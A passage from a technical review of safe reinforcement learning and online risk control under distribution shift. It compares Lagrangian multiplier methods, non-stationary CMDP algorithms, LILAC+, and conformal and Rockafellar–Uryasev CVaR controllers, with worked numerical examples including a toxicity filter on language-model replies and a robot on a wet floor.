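Sootla and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in performance between PID control and an ordinary multiplier in TRPO, even after a lot of tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID control lowered the mean cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th-percentile cost from 64 to 83. A Lagrangian method that constrained CVaR had a mean cost of 1.0 and a 99th-percentile cost of 39. In this task, the choice of what to constrain affected the tail more than the speed of the multiplier did.

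### Learning rates that depend on the multiplier

"Adaptive" can describe a learning rate (the size of the steps that change the policy) that changes with λ, a policy that changes its behaviour with λ, or learning that follows a changing environment. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the learning rate.

They start from the observation that a good learning rate for one λ can be a bad one for another. In a simulated car task, 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when λ was 1, and the reverse was true when λ was 5. A larger λ makes the training objective change more sharply as the policy moves, so the same step is more likely to overshoot. Chen and colleagues derive two rules from bounds on the error of each step:

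- Inverse-linear: learning rate = H₁/(λ + H₂)
- Inverse-quadratic: learning rate = H₁/(λ + H₂)²

The designer chooses the constants H₁ and H₂ separately for each rule. With the paper's values for the linear rule, 0.001 and 3, the learning rate is 0.00025 at λ = 1 and half that at λ = 5. The derivation assumes that the objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The researchers acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning. The practical version also updates λ with a PID controller.

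In tests on four tasks, with five runs each and a limit of 10 on the mean cost, both rules beat all four constant learning rates in two tasks and roughly matched the best one in the other two. When the settings in the car task were rescaled by factors from 0.2 to 4, the rules improved reward more clearly than safety. Over the eight versions, the average return was 514 with a constant rate, 529 with the linear rule and 531 with the quadratic rule, but the mean cost met the limit in five, four and five versions respectively.

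The environment doesn't change in any of these tests either. After a shift, a higher λ would reduce the learning rate, which could keep the policy stable but also slow its response. The paper doesn't test which effect is larger.

### A policy that takes the multiplier as an input

In the wet-floor example, much of the delay comes from retraining the policy after each change in λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) removes that step by training one policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs.

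The algorithm trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for each of many sampled values of λ, then fixes the policy's weights. During operation, the system runs for a short period, compares the result with its requirement, and updates λ with a constant step. It then feeds the new value to the policy, so behaviour can change immediately.

The researchers had another reason for this design. Suppose a robot patrols two rooms connected by a hallway. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room, and otherwise earns a reward of 1 for each step in the hallway. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back. Each room has its own multiplier, which acts as a reward for being there:

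- If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the hallway whenever it can and spends only half its time in the rooms.
- If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in that room for ever.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so training has no reason to prefer the right one.

The best policy is to choose at random between the two available moves, but training does not find it with any fixed pair of multipliers. Letting the multipliers keep changing solves the problem. When the robot neglects a room, that room's multiplier rises until the robot goes there, then falls while the robot stays. No single policy in this sequence is correct, but on average the robot spends a third of its time in each room.

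Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the requirements in the long run with probability one. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the multiplier λ and B is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from the requirement. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with a margin and that training finds the best policy for each λ. A smaller η tightens the reward guarantee but makes λ adjust more slowly.

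In one plotted switch on the patrol problem, the policy from ordinary primal-dual training changed about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier λ crossed 1, while the policy with λ as an input changed in the same round as the crossing. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met their requirements over 200,000 steps.

These tests used the same environment for training and operation. On a wet floor, a higher λ would make the robot switch to a more cautious driving style that it had learned on dry floors. That is enough if one of those styles is safe on a wet floor. If none is, λ keeps rising beyond the values used in training, where the policy's behavior is unreliable.

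Switching is also poorly suited to a tail limit. Suppose a robot alternates between a policy with a cost of 50 in every episode and one with a cost of zero. The mean cost is 25, which meets a limit of 25, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a running record of the constraint, added to the state, instead of a multiplier. At each step, the reward includes a bounded term for the change in that record. This bounded term makes it possible to prove limits on lost reward and total constraint violation. Sootla and colleagues' method also tracks the constraint in the state, but its ideal form uses an infinite penalty for violations.

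### Learning when rewards, costs and dynamics change

In a non-stationary CMDP, the rewards, costs or transition probabilities can differ from one episode to the next. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, allow all three to change. Rewritten for costs, their multiplier update is:

λ ← λ + η (estimated cost − d − ξλ), kept between 0 and χ

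The ξλ term gradually reduces the effect of old violations on the multiplier, and χ caps the multiplier's value. The algorithm also resets the policy at regular intervals to choose actions uniformly at random, so that it explores the new conditions. On a separate schedule, it discards old data so that its cost estimates use only recent episodes.

Forgetting can make λ settle too low. In the wet-floor example with ξ = 0.5, λ would settle at about 3.8 instead of 4, and the cost would stay at about 26.9. Resetting the policy could be worse, because a robot that picks actions at random may cause the accidents the limit is meant to prevent. The theory's total includes those violations, but the theory doesn't rule them out.

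The algorithm needs to know in advance roughly how much the environment will change. Variation budgets measure this by adding up the changes in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from each episode to the next. A further budget adds up the changes in the best policy. The designer must also have one of two other pieces of information:

- A forecast of how much the costs and dynamics will vary between restarts. Some policy must meet the limit in every episode, but it doesn't need a margin. The algorithm then uses a positive ξ and no ceiling.
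- A margin γ by which some policy can meet the limit in every episode. The algorithm then sets ξ to zero and χ to 2H/γ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 steps and a margin of 5, for example, λ can't exceed 40.

Ding and Lavaei prove that, for problems small enough to list every state and action and with a known margin, both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than M^(2/3) × B^(1/3), apart from other factors. M is the number of episodes and B is the combined variation budget. If B stays the same, going from 1,000 episodes to a million reduces the bound on the average violation per episode by a factor of ten. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to M and so does the total bound, so the average bound doesn't improve.

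A designer who uses a forecast instead of a margin can trade reward against safety. At one extreme, the bound on lost reward grows like M^(2/3) and the bound on violation like M^(5/6). At the other, both grow like M^(3/4).

### Occasional disturbances and lasting changes

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, use a different measure of change, which they call corruption (C). They add up the distance in each episode between the actual average rewards and the closest fixed set of values, do the same for costs, and define C as the larger total.

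Corruption and variation can differ enormously. Suppose the cost of one action is normally 0 over 10,000 episodes:

| Change in the action's cost | Variation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 for a single episode, then returns to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 halfway through and stays there | 1 | 5,000 |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 every episode | 9,999 | 5,000 |

Stradi and colleagues' algorithms keep lost reward and total violation to the order of √T + C, where T is the number of episodes. In this example √T is 100, so the bound is useful for a brief disturbance. After a lasting change it allows thousands of units of violation, and Ding and Lavaei's bound fits better. Stradi and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities never change, so their bound doesn't cover the wet floor.

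If C is known, their algorithm, NS-SOPS, widens the margin of error on each reward and cost estimate to allow for corruption, then picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable values within those margins. If C is unknown, a second procedure runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for C and learns which copy to follow. This is a practical advantage over the approach of Ding and Lavaei, who assume the designer knows the variation budgets and leave detecting the amount of change automatically to future work.

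The two papers also define regret, or lost reward, differently. Ding and Lavaei use dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with the best safe policy for each episode's conditions. Stradi and colleagues use static regret, which compares it with the best single policy for the whole period. If half the days are wet, the dynamic comparison uses one policy for dry days and another for wet days, while the static comparison must use the same policy throughout.

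Static regret compares the learner with a fixed policy, but that policy only has to meet the limit on average across all episodes. It can exceed the limit on wet days and make up for it on dry ones, which is not allowed in dynamic regret. So neither kind of regret is always harder to keep low, and the two papers' bounds are not directly comparable.

### When slack cancels a violation

Suppose a robot has a mean cost of 45 per episode in its first 50 episodes and 5 in the next 50, with a limit of 25. It exceeds the limit by a total of 1,000, then falls below it by the same total. Ding and Lavaei's measure of violation is zero, because episodes below the limit cancel those above it. They defend this choice with examples such as energy supply, where a surplus can offset a shortage. Stradi and colleagues count only the violations, so their total is 1,000. They point out that avoiding one collision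 doesn't undo a previous crash.

The guarantee from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also concerns the average over time, and the theorem from Chen and colleagues limits the average cost over all rounds of training. Under both, a long safe period can offset a short dangerous one. The floor at zero, however, limits how much slack a multiplier can accumulate, so once λ reaches zero, further safe rounds don't delay its response to a later violation.

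Even Stradi and colleagues' stricter total is based on the policy's mean cost in each episode. With a limit of 25, the 90/10 policy from earlier therefore adds nothing to it, however many bad episodes occur.

### LILAC+: changing the constraint before the shift

All the multiplier methods so far respond only after costs change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that even temporary violations during adaptation are unacceptable for physical systems. A system that could predict a shift might avoid these violations.

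*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) introduced LILAC, which learns a hidden variable that describes the current conditions and predicts its next value. It had no safety limits. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, builds on the idea with LILAC+, which uses predictions to tighten constraints in advance. It has three kinds of constraint:

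- **Context-based constraints** change with the current and predicted conditions. A car might have to leave a larger gap when the system expects heavier traffic.
- **Adaptation-speed constraints** compare how fast conditions should change with how fast the system has recently managed to adapt. If the change is likely to be too fast, the limits tighten further.
- **Soft-to-hard constraints** turn what remains of a total cost budget into a limit on the next step. With a budget of 20 and ten steps left, the basic limit is 2. High predicted risk might halve it to 1.

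If the policy proposes an action that breaks any of these limits, a filter replaces it with a permitted one. If every step stays within the third kind of limit, the total cost can never exceed the budget, so its CVaR can't either. But the filter has to predict the cost of each action correctly and have a safe alternative available. On an unexpectedly wet floor, it may mispredict the cost of braking late.

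Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a driving simulator where a car merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The table shows averages over 30 runs with ten random seeds under the strongest changes. A violation is a time step with unsafe behaviour.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
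| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had about a third as many violations as the version with fixed constraints, and 8% less reward. It stayed slightly closer to other vehicles on average, so it didn't avoid violations simply by keeping its distance all the time. Versions with only one or two of the three constraint types had more violations than the full system.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors and could be wrong. The test is more a measure of how much it helps to respond to known conditions than of how well the method detects a shift. It also leaves out PID control, other non-stationary methods and a stricter set of fixed constraints, which might have reduced violations with a similar loss of reward. Tomashevskiy calls for stronger baselines and tests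 in more settings.

### A missing combination: CVaR in a changing environment

The table summarises what each method limits and the conditions its experiments or proofs cover.

| Method | What it limits | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | Mean episode cost | Fixed environment |
| Adaptive primal-dual method | Mean discounted cost | Fixed environment |
| Policy with λ as an input | Long-run average | Fixed environment |
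| Ding and Lavaei's method | Total violation of the mean limit, with cancellation | Changing rewards, costs and dynamics |
| NS-SOPS | Total violation of the mean limit, without cancellation | Changing rewards and costs |
| LILAC+ | Mean total cost, plus cost at each step | Changing traffic and sensor noise |

None of them constrains CVaR. No paper, including the 2026 papers on safe continual learning, appears to use primal-dual training to enforce a CVaR limit while adapting to a changing environment.

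In principle, a designer could feed the CVaR of recent episodes into a PID controller, but the CVaR estimate is noisier than the mean. In a batch of 100 episodes, one extra failure with a cost of 100 raises the mean by 1 but raises the CVaR at α = 0.1 by 10. With K_D = 0.3, the derivative term would then add 3 to λ, compared with 0.3 if the controller used the mean. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their proportional and derivative terms to cope with noisy measurements of the mean. A CVaR controller would need more smoothing, which would bring back some of the delay that these terms are supposed to remove.

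In the earlier example, where the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, a single batch can easily mislead. Before the shift, the policy meets its limit, but about 32% of batches contain at least three failures and so push λ up. After the shift, the policy exceeds its limit, but 23% of batches still appear to meet it and push λ down. Larger batches would reduce both errors, but the robot would have to complete more episodes under the new conditions before each update.

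Another option is to fix the threshold ν in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which turns the CVaR constraint into a limit on an ordinary average, the kind of constraint that Ding and Lavaei analyse. The state would then have to include the accumulated cost, and dividing by α would make the possible costs ten times as large at α = 0.1, which would loosen the bounds. The best ν would also change with the environment. An outdated ν would only make training too cautious, but the algorithm would have to track ν, λ and the policy at once. A controller that keeps the policy fixed and adjusts a single threshold has much less to relearn.

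## Controlling realised tail loss online with an adjustable threshold

A system can respond to a shift without retraining its policy if it has a setting that makes it more or less cautious. For example, a chatbot might withhold any reply whose predicted toxicity is above a threshold u. Lowering u blocks more replies and takes effect from the next reply. An online controller adjusts u after observing the loss in each round. The goal is to limit the realised CVaR, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred over a stretch of operation.

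### Adaptive conformal inference

The idea comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's single prediction into a set of plausible answers. The standard version measures the model's errors on separate calibration data and makes the set wide enough to cover, for example, 90% of the correct answers in those data. The next correct answer has about a 90% chance of being in the set if the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition.

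Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every prediction. Their setting u is the miss rate used to calculate the set, so a lower u gives a wider set:

u ← u + η (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the answer was outside the set and 0 if it was inside, and η is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers u by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

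The proof is based on the sum of these updates. The total change in u equals η times the allowed number of misses minus the actual number. But u can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and u rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction misses and u falls. Because the total change in u is limited, the number of misses must stay close to the allowed number. With the settings above, the miss rate after 10,000 predictions is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, however the data change.

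Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily stock volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, sets with a fixed u often missed the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets kept their coverage near 90% over two-year windows. The paper's main plots show four of the twelve stocks tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

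*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the data stream. For example, a method whose sets included every possible answer on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth would satisfy a 90% guarantee. A larger step size reacts faster to a shift but makes the sets swing more between too wide and too narrow.

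### Conformal decision theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to decisions. The miss becomes any loss between 0 and 1, and the target becomes a limit d on the average loss:

u ← u + η (d − loss)

The method needs a safe setting to fall back on. If u stays at or below this setting for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be within the target. The allowance of K rounds matters for a robot that can't change course immediately. After t rounds, the average loss is at most:

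d + ((starting setting − safe setting)/η + K) / t

Suppose u starts at 1, the safe setting is 0 and η is 0.05. If K = 1, the average loss after 1,000 rounds can exceed the target by at most 0.021. If the robot needs 50 rounds to become safe (K = 50), this limit rises to 0.07.

One test used a video of pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. A simulated robot had to cross the scene while keeping an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The adjustable setting was the weight on avoiding people, so here a higher value meant more caution. The table includes a planner that used adaptive conformal inference to predict where people would go.

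| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
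| Always cautious | none | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

Every planner met the target for average distance, even the one that ignored people, so the guarantee can't explain why the controller avoided collisions at the larger step sizes. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the avoidance to fast updates, which let the robot react as people came closer. The comparison covers only one scene, with the same start and goal each time.

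In a simulated factory, the controller adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt to keep failed grasps at or below 5%. Over 1,000 runs, it did about as well as a method that knew the true failure rates.

### Why controlling the average doesn't control the tail

The proof works because the updates add up to the total loss. Suppose the target is an average loss of 0.05. In one run of 100 rounds, every loss is 0.05, while in another, ten losses are 0.5 and the rest are zero. Both runs leave u where it started, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.05 in the first run and 0.5 in the second.

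At α = 0.1, limiting the mean loss to 0.02 would keep CVaR within 0.2, because CVaR can't exceed the mean divided by α. But this would rule out the run with a constant loss of 0.05, even though its CVaR is also 0.05, well below 0.2.

Controlling the average CVaR of short batches doesn't work either. Suppose there are ten batches of 100 rounds, and every loss is 1 in one batch and 0 in the other nine. The batch CVaRs average 0.1, but the CVaR of all 1,000 losses is 1.

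### Rockafellar–Uryasev conformal inference

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, solve this problem with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied adaptive learning rates.) For a given tail threshold ν, the formula is an ordinary average, so each round can have its own surrogate loss:

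surrogate = ν + (loss − ν)⁺ / α

The outer update compares the surrogate with the CVaR limit d:

u ← u − η (surrogate − d)

For example, take α = 0.1, d = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and η = 0.05:

- A loss of 0.3 gives a surrogate of 0.1 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.1, which is 1.9 above the limit. The setting falls by 0.095.
- A loss of 0.05 gives a surrogate of 0.1, which is 0.1 below the limit. The setting rises by 0.005.

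Nineteen rounds with the small loss offset one round with the large loss, so if exactly one round in 20 has the large loss, the surrogate averages 0.2 and u stays level. The CVaR of these losses is only 0.175, so the controller is slightly too cautious. With ν set to the VaR, 0.05, the surrogate would average 0.175 and u could rise.

To find this better threshold, the inner update sets ν after each round to the value that minimises the total surrogate over all losses so far, plus a penalty for distance from the middle of the loss range. The penalty keeps ν from changing sharply when there are few losses. Its weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the recorded losses eventually outweigh it. This method, AdaGrad-FTRL, adjusts its step size automatically, so the designer has to choose only η.

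The threshold can make the controller too cautious at first. For losses between 0 and 1, ν starts at 0.5, so even a loss of zero gives a surrogate of 0.5. In the example, even if no losses occurred, u would fall by about 0.05 over the first six rounds, before ν dropped below 0.2.

The inner update also weights old and new losses equally, so after 9,000 rounds without a loss, a new pattern of frequent losses would take about 1,000 rounds to move ν away from zero. Until then, zero is still the best fixed threshold for the run as a whole, but it overstates the tail risk of the new losses taken alone. For example, if every new loss were 0.15, their CVaR would be 0.15, within the limit of 0.2, but each surrogate would be 1.5, so u would fall.

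### Why the realised CVaR approaches its limit

Chen and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the realised CVaR is at most d + C/√T. The constant C depends on α, the limit, the step size and the ranges of the losses and the setting. The bound holds for any pattern of losses, including one that an opponent chooses after seeing u.

The proof has to account for the changing threshold, because the average surrogate is guaranteed to be at least the CVaR only when ν is fixed. Suppose the losses alternate between 0 and 1, and ν happens to equal each upcoming loss. The surrogate then averages 0.5, although the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. Chen and colleagues show that the inner update can't gain much from such matches, because its total surrogate differs from that of the best fixed threshold by at most an amount that grows with √T.

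It remains to show that the average surrogate stays close to the limit. As in the earlier proofs, the total change in u measures how far the surrogates have cumulatively exceeded the limit, so u must not fall indefinitely. When u drops below its range, the system uses a fallback with zero loss. But the surrogate can still exceed the limit if ν is above d, and then u keeps falling. A series of zero losses eventually lowers ν, which brings the surrogate below the limit and lets u recover. Having to account for ν makes this proof harder than the one for average loss.

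The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With losses between 0 and 1, α = 0.1, d = 0.2, η = 0.05 and u starting at 1, the paper's bound allows the CVaR to exceed its limit by about 0.34 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. With the same step size and an immediate fallback, the conformal decision theory bound on average loss allows an excess of only 0.002 after 10,000 rounds.

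Chen and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing ν can guarantee a gap smaller than order √T between its total surrogate and that of the best fixed threshold. Their inner update therefore has the best possible rate, though its constant at α = 0.1 is nearly six times the theoretical minimum.

### How it differs from a Lagrange multiplier

The outer update is a form of integral control, like the ordinary multiplier update, except that a violation lowers u instead of raising λ. The main difference is that u changes the next decision directly, whereas a new multiplier usually has no effect until the policy has retrained. The controller's guarantee also doesn't require a neural network to find a good policy.

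The controller is limited to behaviours that the setting already provides. For example, a speed limit can slow a robot on a wet floor but can't improve how it brakes. The controller's updates also don't include reward, so a controller that used the fallback in every round would meet the CVaR limit without doing anything useful. Primal-dual training, by contrast, maximises reward within the constraint.

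### Testing on toxic language

Chen and colleagues tested the method on replies from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. A classifier scored each candidate reply, and a filter rejected those scoring above u. The loss was the highest true toxicity among the accepted replies, or zero if the filter rejected them all. The limit on CVaR was 0.1 at α = 0.15.

The test used scores from Detoxify, an existing toxicity model, in place of human ratings of the replies. The filter used another version of Detoxify that the researchers had deliberately biased by retraining it on only the most and least toxic examples.

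Three regimes sampled replies according to their rank in the filter's own scores. The mix of replies stayed the same in the uniform regime, while toxic replies gradually became more common in the adversarial regime. The third regime added sudden jumps, with the average rank varying between roughly the 33rd and 83rd percentiles.

After the first 100 rounds, which the researchers discarded, the controller kept the realised CVaR close to 0.1 in all three regimes. The CVaR fluctuated more under the shifts, and u fell as toxic replies became more common. For comparison, the researchers calibrated a fixed threshold on the first 1,000 samples. It was so low that the CVaR stayed well below the limit throughout, so the fixed filter was too cautious. The test is therefore evidence that adaptation can avoid unnecessary blocking, but not that it can prevent a violation that a fixed filter would have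 allowed.

The paper also doesn't report how many replies each filter blocked, so the benefit to users is unclear. The shifts were relatively easy to handle because they changed how often the classifier gave high scores. A harder test would include toxic replies that the classifier rated as harmless, because lowering u would then block many good replies before the toxic ones.

### Testing on a portfolio

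The second test used market data from 1991 to 2025. The setting u was the fraction of a portfolio invested in the S&P 500 index of US stocks, with the rest in an index of ten-year US government bonds. The loss was the negative of the daily return, with a limit of 1% on the average loss over the worst 15% of days.

Chen and colleagues tracked the CVaR over a moving 180-day window. Its average stayed near the limit over the full period, with moderate increases around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the market turbulence that began in 2020. The controller reduced its investment in shares during these periods and increased it again when markets were calmer.

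The comparison portfolio had a fixed share of stocks, chosen to meet the limit over the first 1,000 days. Its CVaR rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic began. The paper gives conflicting accounts of 1991–2001. The main text describes the fixed portfolio as too conservative, but the appendix reports that its CVaR eventually exceeded the limit.

The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to this portfolio. The proof assumes that the loss falls to its minimum when u drops below zero, but in the test the portfolio then held only bonds, which can also lose money. The results are therefore evidence of how the method performs without a guaranteed fallback.

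### A good run can end badly

The guarantee covers the CVaR of the whole run, so a long period of low losses can mask a short period of very high ones. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and over 10,000 rounds the first 9,900 losses are 0 and the last 100 are 1. The worst 10% of rounds consist of those 100 losses and 900 zeros, so the CVaR is 0.1, which is within a limit of 0.2. Over the last 1,000 rounds alone, the CVaR is 1, because the worst 10% are the 100 rounds with a loss of 1.

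The controller would usually react well before 100 such losses. After the quiet period, ν is zero, so a loss of 1 gives a surrogate of 10 and lowers u by 0.49 with a step size of 0.05. Three losses take u from 1 to below zero, where the fallback takes over. With a step size of 0.001, this would take just over 100 losses. The guarantee applies at both step sizes, so a designer can't use it alone to decide whether the controller reacts fast enough.

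Restarting the algorithm every 1,000 rounds wouldn't give a useful guarantee for each period because, with the settings above, the allowed excess over 1,000 rounds is larger than 1, the maximum loss. A moving window, like the one in the portfolio test, is still useful for monitoring, but the theorem doesn't bound the CVaR within it.

### Bounded losses, delayed feedback and a safe fallback

The algorithm requires the smallest and largest possible losses in advance. These are easy to specify for a toxicity score, but a market loss or the damage from a crash may have no obvious maximum. Setting a very high maximum keeps the theorem valid but loosens the bound roughly in proportion to that maximum.

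The algorithm also needs the true loss in each round before it can update u. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) describes conformal decision theory as a setting where the system observes the true outcome only after a delay. The updates as written assume that the outcome arrives before the next decision. For a chatbot, a human rating might arrive days later or not at all.

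A long feedback delay makes the controller respond late and then overshoot. Suppose feedback arrives 100 rounds late in the example above, and the controller applies each update when it arrives. All 100 maximal losses can occur before u changes. When the feedback arrives, each loss lowers u by 0.49, for a total of 49. Since u rises by only 0.01 per safe round, it would take about 4,900 rounds to return to its old value, and the system would use the fallback for nearly all of that time.

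The fallback may be the hardest requirement to meet. A chatbot can withhold its reply, and a prediction set can include every possible answer, but a robot may have no equivalent. In the pedestrian test, the planner based on prediction sets sometimes had no permitted path and stopped, and people then walked into the robot. Conformal decision theory requires only that the average loss come within the target after K rounds of caution. The proof by Chen and colleagues is stricter because it requires zero loss as soon as u drops below its range.

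### Guarantees for the next case

Some other methods choose u before deployment and limit the risk of the next case instead of the average over a run. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) add one imaginary case with the maximum loss to n calibration cases, then choose the least cautious setting that keeps the average of all n + 1 losses within the target. The expected loss on the next case is also within the target if the cases are exchangeable and a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

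The second condition can fail, for example when braking harder prevents one crash but causes another. The expected loss can then be close to its maximum despite the calibration. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the problem is limited when the designer chooses from a short list of settings and has plenty of independent data. With 100 settings, 1,000 calibration cases and a maximum loss of 1, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most 0.056. The online methods don't need the second condition, because their proofs rely only on the losses that occurred and on the fallback.

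Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to CVaR by replacing each loss with the Rockafellar–Uryasev surrogate. They choose the surrogate's threshold ν using separate data and then keep it fixed. Conformal risk control averages the calibration cases together with one imaginary case that has the maximum loss. With α = 0.1, ν = 0.1 and a maximum loss of 1, the imaginary case has a surrogate of 9.1, so the surrogates of 99 calibration cases must average 0.11 or less to meet a CVaR limit of 0.2. With 999 cases, the average can be as high as 0.19.

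Yeh and colleagues also train the model with the calibration step included, so it learns to make predictions that remain useful after calibration. They report better average performance in tumour detection and battery storage than with calibration alone. In the battery task, the method limited the tail risk of financial losses. But the guarantee still requires exchangeable data, so it doesn't cover a later shift in the data.

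These guarantees also hold only on average over possible calibration datasets. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) calculate that a calibration dataset of 500 cases has a 48% chance of leading to a miss rate above a 10% target. They add a safety margin that shrinks as more data arrive. With high probability, the expected loss then stays within the target at every dataset size, rather than only on average over time. The data must be independent draws from one distribution, or the designer must know the density ratio between the old and new conditions. The method limits expected loss, though a surrogate with a fixed ν could in principle extend it to CVaR.

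### Learning decisions online

Two recent methods update the decisions themselves as data arrive. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, minimise CVaR while both the costs and the tail fraction α change. For example, an investor might switch from α = 0.2 to α = 0.05 in a downturn. They bound the dynamic regret, which here is the total gap between the CVaR in each round and the lowest CVaR possible in that round. This regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the costs and the tail fraction change slowly enough.

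The bound covers only the total, so a long run can still include a short bad period. The algorithm needs several sampled costs per round to estimate the CVaR, and achieving the best rate over 1,000 rounds requires on the order of 100 samples per round. The theory also assumes that the cost is convex in the decision and has a smooth distribution, which excludes the 90/10 example. Wang and colleagues minimise CVaR instead of limiting it, so even the lowest achievable value could be too high.

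Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address a shift that the learner itself causes. Each new policy chooses different actions, so losses recorded under earlier policies don't directly measure its risk. Their method estimates that risk by giving more weight to past cases that the new policy would be likely to produce, and by assuming the maximum loss for the next case. It then adds a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all candidate policies, and allows only candidates whose estimated risk plus this margin is within the target.

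Without a margin that covers all the candidates, the designer could easily pick one whose risk looked low by chance, as in the earlier example of ten tested policies. The guarantee is that, as data accumulate, the chance of deploying a policy whose risk exceeds the target in any given round falls to a chosen level or below. It requires a finite list of candidates and a fallback policy already known to be safe. It also covers expected loss rather than CVaR, and assumes that the situations the system faces always come from the same distribution. This assumption allows for changes in the robot's own behaviour, but not for a move from quiet corridors to a crowded hospital.

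## Comparing fixed, robust and adaptive methods on one shifting system

The numbers in this example are made up. A robot runs a series of episodes, with a loss of 100 for each failure and 0 for every other episode. The limit on CVaR is 25 at α = 0.1. For the first 1,000 episodes, the robot's standard policy fails 2% of the time. Then the floor gets wet, and the policy's failure rate rises to 10%.

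### A fixed policy and a robust policy

Suppose the standard policy was trained under the CVaR limit. On the dry floor its CVaR is 20, which meets the limit. On the wet floor, every episode in the worst 10% is a failure, so the CVaR rises to 100. The policy doesn't change in response to failures, so the CVaR stays at 100 until someone intervenes.

A more cautious designer might prepare for failures to become five times as common. The α/k result then requires the policy to meet the limit at α = 0.02 in training, so it can fail in at most 0.5% of episodes. A policy at that maximum fails in 2.5% of episodes on the wet floor, which puts its CVaR exactly at the limit of 25. A sixfold rise in failures would bring the CVaR to 30.

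### An adaptive controller

The third method keeps the standard policy and adds a control setting u, such as a speed limit, where 0 means stopping and 1 means full speed. Suppose the chance of failure is 2% × u on the dry floor and 10% × u on the wet one. If u goes above 1, the robot still drives at full speed.

The controller is a simplified form of Rockafellar–Uryasev (RU) conformal inference that scales costs to between 0 and 1 and fixes the tail threshold ν at 0. The limit becomes 0.25, and each failure gives a surrogate loss of 1/0.1 = 10. With a step size of 0.01, a failure lowers u by 0.0975 and a safe episode raises it by 0.0025.

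On the wet floor the surrogate averages 10 × 0.1u = u, so the expected change in u per episode is −0.01 × (u − 0.25), and the gap between u and 0.25 shrinks by 1% per episode. If u is 1 when the floor gets wet, its expected value reaches 0.3 after about 270 episodes and about 14 failures. It then approaches 0.25, where the robot fails in 2.5% of episodes, the same rate as the robust policy.

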